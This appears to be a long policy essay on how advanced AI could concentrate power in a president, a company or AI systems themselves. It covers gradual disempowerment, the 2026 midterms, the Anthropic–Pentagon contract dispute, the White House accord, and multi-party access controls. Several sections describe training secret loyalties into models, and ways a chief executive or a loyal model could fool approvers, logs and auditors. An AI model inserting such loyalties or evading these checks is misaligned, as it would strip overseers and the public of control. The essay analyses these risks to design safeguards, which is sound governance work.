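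### When a state stops needing its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why governments and economies mostly serve people's interests. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also can't neglect people for long because they need their work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so a government that impoverished its people would also ruin its own finances.

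That would change if AI did most of the work. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would lose little when its citizens were poor or on strike. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, applies this to democracies. Even a selfish government currently has reasons to look after its citizens, because they work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel when they are happy and healthy.

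An AI workforce would also let big projects run without a big staff. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to convince their workers that what the organisation is doing is at least acceptable. If AI did the work, they would have far fewer people to convince.

Power can concentrate over years without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes them easier to replace. AI companies can also spend their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, and favourable policies then bring them more profits. A government that noticed the problem late would face richer companies than before, and citizens who had lost their bargaining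 power could give it less support.

This account may not end with a small group in charge. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems themselves, while Hadshar thinks it could go instead to the few people who control the best AI. That step is less certain because competition might keep strong models widely available, governments might redistribute the gains, and leaders might hesitate to rely on AI they don't trust. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

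### A president without reluctant officials

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Department of Justice, thinks the main limit on American presidents has been practical. A president is responsible for nearly three million federal employees but can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely. Officials decide the rest, and those who dislike an order can delay it or interpret it narrowly. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

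*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how AI could remove this limit. In this scenario, the president's staff train a model on speeches, executive orders and social media posts until it can predict the president's views on matters the president has never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic labelling. Agencies run every memo and recommendation through the model, which flags anything that departs from those views. The president occasionally checks a few decisions, and the staff use the corrections to keep the model accurate.

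Rozenshtein thinks this is possible with current AI or will be within a few years, so it could begin before takeoff. In early 2025, officials used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. The same tools could search officials' messages for signs of dissent, though sorting emails is much simpler than running an agency.

Obedient agencies would make a president's other powers more useful. More than 40 declared national emergencies are still in effect, and each gives the president additional authority. Congress also set harsh penalties for many offences, assuming that officials would pursue only serious cases. A president could use AI to find every violation and then punish only opponents.

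Courts would have trouble responding to a gradual power grab. When Truman seized the steel mills, a judge could block a single public order. If thousands of agency decisions each move slightly closer to what the president wants, there is no such order to block. Recent Supreme Court rulings also favour presidential control of the executive branch. Congress could require agencies to get its approval before using powerful AI, but the president could veto the bill.

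Officials can check a president by stalling, but no statute protects their ability to do so. An agency can replace them with AI for good reasons, to save money and serve the public faster, and this eliminates the check without a vote on removing it.

### When a government relies on the company it should restrain

Hadshar illustrates the economic route with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists. The government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

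By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, which together control 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the president drops the idea. By 2035 the two companies' executives could seize control of the council, but they already get the decisions they want.

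Antitrust fails in this story even though the government has time to use it. Merger review is one of the faster tools available, and the president wants to act, but the advice on whether to do so comes from the company's own AI.

Elections could continue throughout a slow power grab. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes voters who choose the candidate offering the most generous benefits and are content because they are getting richer. In this scenario, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

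### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are an early test of whether AI money can buy political influence. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light regulation and a single federal law to override state laws.

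The network did poorly. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

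But the industry's opponents spent more. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million from groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Some of the opposing money came from Anthropic, a major backer of Public First, which is a network that wants stronger safeguards. The midterms were therefore partly a contest between AI companies.

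In the most expensive fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Bores lost despite about $15 million in support from Public First. The industry's spending may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't get a friendlier candidate.

Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency groups use the same tactic to reward friendly politicians and improve their win rates. Such spending could still buy goodwill in Congress that election results would not show. For now, though, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to make strong AI legislation much more likely.

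The midterms are therefore evidence against the idea that AI companies can already buy the election results they want. They are weaker evidence about a later stage of takeoff, when the companies could be far richer. Hadshar suggests that a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI might make trillions of dollars a year. At $1 trillion a year, it would take in $27.9 million about every 15 minutes. Voters in 2026 also still had economic importance, which AI might later take away.

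Companies can also gain influence without winning elections. Five weeks before the vote, President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord that let AI companies supervise themselves. Görgen notes that the accord calls its commitments "morally binding" and gives no public authority the power to impose penalties. Nobody has shown that money bought the accord, but the companies got it while public opinion was turning against them. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 foreign policy experts, almost all agreed that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector.

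### How long democracies take to fail

Democracies have often declined within a few years without AI. In *Disruption or Erosion?*, the political scientist Kevin Walz counts 94 episodes of democratic decline since 1900, 73% of which lasted five years or less.

Walz separates fast declines from slow ones at five years because that is about the length of an election period. A leader can change the rules so quickly that no fair election comes in time, or slowly enough that opponents struggle to recognise the danger and organise against it. Slow declines have become more common since 1989, but fast ones have continued.

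*Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) compares 31 indicators across 69 completed episodes of autocratization to find which institutions weaken first. On average, checks by courts, legislatures and other state bodies declined first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. In countries with longer experience of democracy, the media and civil society tended to weaken earlier and checks by state bodies later.

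Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 episodes. The researchers count an episode only after a substantial and sustained decline, so the data exclude attempts that opponents stopped early. The figures therefore don't show that nine in ten attempts to undermine a democracy succeed.

The usual order is a problem for reactive safeguards because they depend on courts and legislatures, which may already be weak while elections still look normal. The earlier Tarn example assumed that the government always needs two years to respond. Suppose instead that the response time grows by six months for every year of takeoff, because Tarn lobbies the government and the government increasingly depends on Tarn's AI. In the ten-year takeoff, enforcement still becomes impossible at year 8.

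| Government starts work | Finishes if it always needs 2 years | Response time if institutions weaken | Finishes if institutions weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Year 4 | 3 years | Year 5 |
| Year 3 | Year 5 | 3.5 years | Year 6.5 |
| Year 4 (journalist's report) | Year 6 | 4 years | Year 8, too late |
| Year 5 | Year 7 | 4.5 years | Year 9.5, too late |

The six-month figure is invented, but it shows how a government could lose its two years to spare even if takeoff were no faster. If the government started one year before the journalist's report, it would have 18 months to spare.

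Safeguards set up in advance can also weaken. Hadshar warns that people in authority might remove limits set by others once those limits become inconvenient. In a slow takeoff, they would have years to do so, and several changes of leadership might give them the opportunity.

### Who would end up in control

The most specific estimates of who might gain power come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a Forethought newsletter post by a writer using the name nonplus. The post gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this amounts to about a 12% risk overall.

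These numbers are informed guesses. nonplus gave wide ranges, combining personal estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed personal estimates. The model can help make the guesses consistent with one another, but it isn't independent evidence for them.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. The post gives this low estimate mainly because a government could notice that a company in its own country was gaining power and intervene.

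That reasoning is more convincing for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. In 2026, governments learned of some AI incidents only months after they happened, and a company could gain a decisive lead in that time if its AI were improving fast enough. A government that depended on the company for tax revenue and advice might also see the danger and still not act. Anyone who doubts that governments would notice in time, or be willing to intervene, should put the company figure higher than 8%.

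If the estimates are roughly right, giving governments more power over AI companies could reduce the smaller risk while increasing the larger one. Hadshar similarly argues that oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Such oversight would also offer little protection against a president and a company working together.

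## Limits on use agreed before takeoff

Some researchers want limits on use that bind both a president and a company before takeoff, to guard against the two acting together. Once in force, such limits require little response time, but those they restrain will have reasons to remove them.

### What a limit has to settle

Suppose Tarn agrees that its AI will not design weapons unless the defence ministry and a committee of the legislature both approve the project. The agreement also has to specify whom it binds. If it covers Tarn but not the ministry, officials could take a copy of the model and design the weapons themselves.

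Someone must then check that Tarn complies. An auditor could spot a weapons project quickly by reading the logs of what staff asked the AI to do, but probably not by relying on Tarn's own quarterly reports.

The hardest part of setting these limits is deciding what happens when someone breaches them. A fine or a lawsuit comes after the breach, and a chief executive who has taken over the state will never have to pay. The consequence has to come early, without long deliberation. For example, the model could refuse the task, or a breach could automatically alert the legislature and cut off Tarn's rented computing power. A limit that only a court can enforce is partly a reactive safeguard, even if everyone signed it years earlier.

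### Forethought's candidate rules

Forethought has listed candidate rules, though it is unsure which would work best. Some would ban certain uses outright. One would forbid AI systems from helping anyone break the law, which would rule out military coups and illegal hacking. Some steps towards a coup may be legal, such as building a secret loyalty into one's own model, so the list would ban those separately. Other rules would bar executives from using AI to undermine their board's oversight, and developers from instructing AI to influence people without their knowledge.

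Other uses would need outside approval or supervision. A private company could not do powerful weapons research without government oversight, and both the legislature and the executive would oversee a government project. Companies and outside auditors would test each model's capability in weapons research to determine when oversight should become stricter. Whether a factory needed oversight would depend on what it could make, regardless of its owners' intentions. For example, a plant that builds general-purpose drones would need oversight if it could quickly and discreetly switch to military ones.

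Hacking is harder to regulate because people have to find a security flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Forethought would therefore let developers use strong hacking skills to protect critical systems first, while several people monitored the work. AI research raises the same problem, since a researcher who trains a model to hide its loyalty might be preparing a coup or testing a way to detect one. The AI could help by default, with reviewers later comparing the logs with the researcher's official duties, or it could refuse until several people approved.

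Forethought recommends making AI with skills such as political strategy and persuasion publicly available wherever possible, because the danger comes from only one side having it.

The rules for governments would limit official AI to legitimate state functions and forbid partisan use. Armed forces would buy AI from several providers. Those providers would have to use AI from different projects in their own design work, so that no single project could corrupt all the products.

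One limit would be to prevent any single person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would have to go through subordinates. Under this arrangement, the colonels who were reluctant to enforce martial law in South Korea in 2024 could still have caused delays. Alternatively, large groups of machines could be restricted to orders that several people have approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More speculatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

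All these rules will face cases their drafters did not foresee. If the AI then follows what the drafters meant, they gain power, because nobody else can see what they intended. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole. Forethought most firmly recommends searching for such cases beforehand, including absurd ones, and testing both the rules and the models on them, which is another reason to start early. Rules that block too much ordinary work also give a plotter a respectable excuse for removing them.

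### Why the leader would refuse later

A project that is already far ahead has little to gain from any of these rules, but before anybody is ahead, agreeing to them can benefit every project. Suppose five projects are competing. Without limits, the winner gains 100 units of whatever it values and each of the others loses 50. With limits, each project gains 10. A project with a one-in-five chance of winning can expect to lose 20 units without limits (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50), so it should agree to the limits.

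With these invented numbers, a project should refuse to agree to limits once its chance of winning rises above 40%. As takeoff begins and one project pulls ahead, its chance will pass 40%, so the only project whose agreement matters will have reason to refuse.

Forethought makes the same argument in words. Even powerful leaders have an interest in preventing anyone from seizing power if they are behind a "veil of ignorance" about who will be in a position to do it. This holds only if leaders recognize how uncertain their own prospects are. If the heads of all five projects each believed they had a 45% chance of winning, none would sign, even though they could not all be right.

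A sitting president also knows more than a company about who will hold power during takeoff. If takeoff seems likely to start and finish within the current term, the president knows who will be commander-in-chief. Legislators could delay limits on the executive until after the next election, since nobody yet knows who will hold office then, but in a fast takeoff that may be too late.

People with no chance of winning the AI race, including most legislators, voters and foreign governments, gain from limits at any time. Their difficulty is getting the leader to accept those limits. In a slow takeoff they might still pass a law over the leader's objections, but in a fast one they probably have to rely on whatever the leader agreed to beforehand.

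Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards in the course of seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A chief executive who first has to remove three safeguards must deliberately plan a power grab, and colleagues may notice.

### Six ways to make a limit bind

How much a limit is worth depends on who can undo it and how fast.

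| Device | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company's leaders | A day |
| Contract with a government | Both sides by amending it, or either by walking away if the terms allow | Days to months |
| Company charter | Usually the board and a majority of shareholder votes | Weeks to months, or days if one person holds most of the votes |
| Licence condition | The agency that set it, often under presidential direction | Days to weeks |
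| Statute | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Months to years, though the executive can stop enforcing it in a day |
| Rule trained into the model | Anyone able to retrain the model | Possibly days |

A pledge is the easiest kind of limit to adopt and to drop. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the promise from its published principles without needing any outsider's agreement.

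A company's charter is harder to change if an outsider has a say. OpenAI announced a change to its corporate structure in December 2024 but did not complete it until October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those ten months would cover most of a one-year takeoff. A founder with a majority of the votes and no outside supervisor could change the charter much faster.

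Licence conditions can tightly restrict a company, but they don't restrict the executive branch. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them within about three weeks, without asking Congress.

Statutes are the slowest limits to undo. The EU needed about eight months just to postpone some duties under its AI Act. But the executive could decline to bring cases, as it can in antitrust, and the statute would then go unenforced unless it also let states, competitors or private citizens sue.

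Rules trained into a model can prevent a breach instead of punishing it. But Forethought points out that any further training could produce a model that disregards them, and technical staff routinely retrain models. The limit therefore also depends on who may operate and alter the model, and with whose approval.

Outsiders can usually see a statute's repeal coming, but they may never learn that Tarn has trained a copy of its model without the rule against secret loyalties. This matters for the timing test because a public attempt to remove a limit can be the first visible reason to act. If Tarn needed a public shareholder vote to drop its ban on weapons work, and the vote took six weeks to arrange, its opponents would have six weeks' warning, which they would not get if Tarn retrained its model instead.

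The devices can also support one another. A statute could require the trained rule, and an auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model to check that nobody had changed it. A plotter would then have to evade the auditor as well as retrain the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. This was a limit on development rather than use, but it depended on the same kind of promise. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

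That argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company does not stop the others, but it was just as true in 2023. In the meantime the race had become closer, and a pause would have hurt Anthropic more. The promise had lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic could withdraw it through an internal procedure, without the consent of any regulator or competitor.

A commitment to pause only if every other leading developer also paused would have been easier to keep, but it would not have restrained any developer until all of them had signed.

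### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon arose from a dispute over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

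The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk. It had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment, it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

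On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline.

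By then the two sides had been exchanging emails and draft wording since early December, and nearly three months of negotiation over two clauses had produced no agreement. The ultimatum lasted three days. In the one-year takeoff, Tarn's opponents would have about five months, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit if they start only after the danger appears.

The two courts that later heard the dispute applied different laws and assessed the risk differently. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models the Pentagon was already using. That left the government's lack of trust in the company, which the judge attributed to Anthropic's public criticism.

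The D.C. Circuit majority took the Pentagon's concern more seriously. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges noted restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. Huamani quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block tasks the Pentagon considered permitted.

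This reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants to train limits into models. Because built-in rules are harder for a customer to ignore than contract terms, a court accepted them as evidence that the supplier was a risk.

The label still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

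The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, objects that a company should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". It wants officials who answer to the public to set the terms of war. The objection is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company able to switch off an army's AI would itself have worrying power. But the appeals court left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks, and they are among the people Forethought's rules are supposed to restrain. A law passed by Congress would avoid both problems.

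Anthropic kept its two limits and risked losing contracts that it told the court could be worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The limits did much less to restrain the Pentagon. Hegseth had said at the February meeting that the department had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns, so it could remove Claude and buy AI without those terms.

If Anthropic had been far ahead of every rival, the government would have lost much more by changing suppliers. Anthropic's refusal would have given it more leverage, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to compel the company, as Hegseth had threatened. A large lead, which a fast takeoff makes more likely, therefore gives both sides more to lose without making the limit more secure.

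### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Their commitments include internal controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, staff with the authority to stop models from hacking, outside assessments and a board committee to review progress, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that the accord is unenforceable for now but leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

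These commitments concern what models might do against their developers' wishes. They don't restrict what a chief executive or a president may ask an obedient model to do. For example, Tarn could sign the accord and comply fully while still reserving its best model for ten people.

The original text included no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates.

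| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies would thus have their first minimum standards about four months after signing. This is faster than legislation usually is, but the promises are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

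The government has more influence over the companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. Austin recounts that Trump had threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of them. Days later Trump appointed the chairman to the task force that manages relations with the companies.

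The task force has also toughened the terms. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and other incidents, the task force declared that companies must report such incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". An administration that can make a voluntary promise compulsory by announcement could presumably relax it the same way. The accord therefore gives little protection if the president is part of the power grab.

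### Companies that police one another

In October, VandeHei and Allen described the leading developers as building a national structure to govern themselves. As part of it, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Sam Altman floated giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI. These plans could spread the wealth from AI without giving anyone else a say in how its owners use the technology.

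The part closest to a limit on use is the joint body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen reports that the companies' representatives have been meeting since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would handle incident reports and coordinate the testing of models before deployment. If "deployment" means release to customers, the tests would miss a model that Tarn kept for itself. The MONITOR Act might also miss such a model.

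A self-regulatory body for AI developers could solve the problem that ended Anthropic's promise to pause, because competitors would accept the same limits together. The brokerage industry's self-regulator can fine or expel its members, and most firms need to belong to trade with the public. Expulsion would be a weaker threat to an AI developer, which would keep its chips, customers and models.

Joint limits also need legal protection, because competitors who agree to restrict what they sell may break antitrust law. Austin reads the accord as a soft waiver, because the accord approves of regular meetings where the companies set safety standards. But the administration could threaten antitrust action against any coordination it disliked, including an agreement to refuse a president's request.

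### Which promises held

In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause but defended two limits in its contract with the Pentagon. A pause would have restrained Anthropic while its rivals moved ahead, whereas the contract terms restrained a customer, and giving them up would have damaged the company's reputation for safety. The terms were also harder to drop quietly, because the Pentagon had to ask for the change and newspapers had reported the dispute.

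Anthropic also benefited from having set the contract limits before the Pentagon depended heavily on Claude. Officials had worked under them for months without complaint, and the company could point to that record in court. If it had first proposed the same terms in February, the Pentagon could have rejected them without having to explain what had changed.

Neither case tested a limit on what a company's own leaders may do with its best model, and neither the accord nor the planned standards body includes one. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging about preventing a power grab that starts inside the leading project, because the promise that most resembled such a limit was the one its maker withdrew.

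The Pentagon case also suggests that the two contract limits would have been stronger if Congress had written them into procurement law. Hegseth could not then have escaped them by changing suppliers, and no single company would have had to bear the consequences of refusing. The president could have asked Congress to repeal the law, but the request would have been public and repeal would have needed votes in both houses. Someone would still have had to check how the Pentagon used the models, which Anthropic could never do.

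## Shared control of access inside the leading project

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, but an AI company can monitor and restrict what happens on its own computers. Multi-party access control applies these restrictions to everyone in the company, including the chief executive. It can block misuse within minutes, which suits a fast takeoff. Its main weakness is that the chief executive often chooses the people who operate it.

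### One request from start to finish

An engineer at Tarn asks to retrain the company's strongest internal model for the interior ministry. The engineer also asks for a copy without the rule against secret loyalties, supposedly to test whether auditors could detect such a loyalty.

Only people on a short list can make such requests. The engineer signs in with a physical security key and states the purpose, the computing power needed and how long the work will take. The request goes to Tarn's head of security, who will take the blame for a leak, and to an outside auditor, which could lose its licence if it approves a misuse. At 9:10 they approve the retraining. The auditor refuses the unprotected copy because such tests should run on a sealed system that no customer uses.

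The model then starts on the approved work. When the engineer tells it to add training examples in which the ministry's AI puts Tarn's chief executive first, it refuses and alerts the auditor. Whether a real model would refuse depends on its training. Forethought imagines a company whose managers argue that an AI engineer should follow any legal instruction, because stricter ethics would make it less productive. An AI trained this way would help insert a secret loyalty if no law forbade it.

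Tarn's system records the request, the approvals, every instruction and reply, each change to the training data, and the computing power used. The auditor's software reads these records as they arrive, and one of the auditor's staff looks at anything suspicious. At 9:40 that person suspends the engineer's access, without needing Tarn's permission. If the retraining finishes, a separate team will check the new model for secret loyalties before the ministry gets it.

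Shared control of access already exists in part. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But this mainly protects the weights from theft, and the security standard Anthropic was applying did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, such as a chief executive planning a power grab.

### If the chief executive makes the request

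**Versions without safeguards.** Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests late in the process, so at some point the company has a version without that training. Tarn could encrypt this version and divide the key among five people, so that any three could unlock it together but two could learn nothing from their parts. A chief executive with one part would need two accomplices, but might instead tell engineers to rewrite the software that requires the key. Changes to that software therefore also need approval from three of the five. Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives.

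**Approval.** Leaders with an obedient AI workforce no longer have to justify their orders to staff. Requiring someone else's approval partly restores that need, because the chief executive has to give a reason that a person with different interests will believe, and the reason stays on record. The chief executive can still lie, for example by describing the work as secret defence research.

Auditors who had no part in training a model should certify it, because the people who trained it could hide what they had done. A chief executive who ordered the training could also try to dismiss the auditors or cut off their access. The auditors need a contract that only the board can end, and a way to reach the directors without going through management.

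**Tamper-evident records.** Tarn can link the entries in its log with digital fingerprints, which are short codes that change completely if anyone alters the text:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a public formula that turns any text into a code, called a fingerprint. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If Tarn sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every minute, the chief executive cannot rewrite yesterday's log without the auditor noticing. The executive could destroy the log or switch off the recording, but then the fingerprints would stop arriving, and the auditor could treat that as an alarm. The method can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, such as work on a hidden computer.

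Forethought wants auditors to check for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Auditors can also compare the computing power Tarn used with the jobs people approved, since an unexplained gap might be a secret training run. But a chief executive could hide a small run inside a large approved one, and retraining a model can take far less computing power than building it. This audit is the least reliable of the checks because a clean result may only mean that the auditors didn't know what to look for.

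### Why minutes are enough

These checks take up very little of the window in the timing test. The system detects a request as soon as someone makes it, approvers can decide in minutes, and they enforce a refusal by leaving the model locked. If the approvers are asleep, the request waits, so delay hurts the company, as it does in merger review.

Blocking a request before it runs matters more as AI gets faster. Forethought expects that an AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. A chief executive who spent a weekend alone with Tarn's model could get two months to two years of planning from each of a great many copies. An auditor who read the log on Monday would be too late to prevent that planning.

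People could not approve every action by a large AI workforce, so they would have to concentrate on the riskiest kinds, such as removing a safeguard or retraining a model. If there were 200 requests a day for such actions and two approvers each spent 15 minutes on every request, the work would take 100 hours a day, or 12 to 13 full-time staff. A large AI company could easily afford that.

Checking a new model for secret loyalties is slower and might take weeks. This can still work in a fast takeoff because the model stays locked until the auditors finish. But each week of testing shortens Tarn's lead by a week, which gives the chief executive a defensible reason to end the testing early.

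### How the checks fail

**The chief executive picks the approvers.** Suppose three approvers would each approve one in five improper requests. If they decide independently, all three will approve the same improper request 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all owe their jobs to the chief executive and always decide alike, they will approve it 20% of the time, and the second and third approvers add no protection. Over ten attempts, the chief executive would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one request past independent approvers, and an 89% chance with approvers who always decide alike. Auditors should therefore also see the requests that approvers refuse, and treat repeated attempts as a warning.

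Shared control of access can weaken as AI replaces staff. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites Anthropic's June 2026 report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. People may still review that code, but they can check each change less closely as the volume grows. A company might also let AI give the required approvals. If both approvers are copies of one model, whoever retrains that model controls both, even though the log still shows two signatures.

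**The government orders the checks removed.** Officials could require a security clearance for access to the project's best model, then refuse to clear the auditor. The project's company might find it hard to resist. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic's staff went to Washington to negotiate, and Semafor reported that its planned share sale added to the pressure. A statute requiring the checks would give a company a legal reason to refuse, but the executive branch might still claim that its emergency powers override the statute.

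**The auditors rely on Tarn's AI.** They need AI to read so many logs, and Tarn's may be the best available. If it is secretly loyal to the chief executive, it could overlook the chief executive's misconduct while reporting everyone else's. The auditors could test for this by planting false evidence of misuse in the logs. The evidence would have to point to the chief executive's account, because even a secretly loyal AI might honestly report misuse by a disloyal engineer. Using a rival company's AI would avoid the problem, unless Tarn's lead was so large that its AI could fool the rival's.

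### Two keys and one president

The US military has long used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may have access to a weapon alone, and each of the two people must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In underground Minuteman launch centres, two officers must act together, and a launch normally requires a second crew elsewhere to do the same. These checks take very little time. By common estimates, the missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president gave the order.

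The rule applies to the people who handle and launch the weapons, but the president alone can order their use. Officers check that the order comes from the president, but neither the defense secretary nor anyone else has to agree to it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

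Officers can refuse an illegal order, and some officials have tried to add informal checks. James Schlesinger, who was defense secretary in 1974, later said he had told commanders to consult him before carrying out unusual orders from President Richard Nixon, though Schlesinger had no legal power to veto a launch. Such checks depend on people being reluctant to obey, and Davidson said in the AXRP interview that current law might allow developers to build military robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

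The usual reason for letting one person decide is that a president might have only minutes to respond to an incoming attack. In a fast takeoff, a chief executive or a president might make the same argument about a race with China. Tarn's two approvers offer no protection if their boss can order both to approve. Someone must be able to refuse the boss, and in a company that is usually the board.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

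Anthropic has an unusual outside check on its leaders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can have up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, divides the votes among several classes of shares.

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors, currently four of seven seats |
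| Class F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Class A | Public investors, the founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

The sale closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion, but they cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

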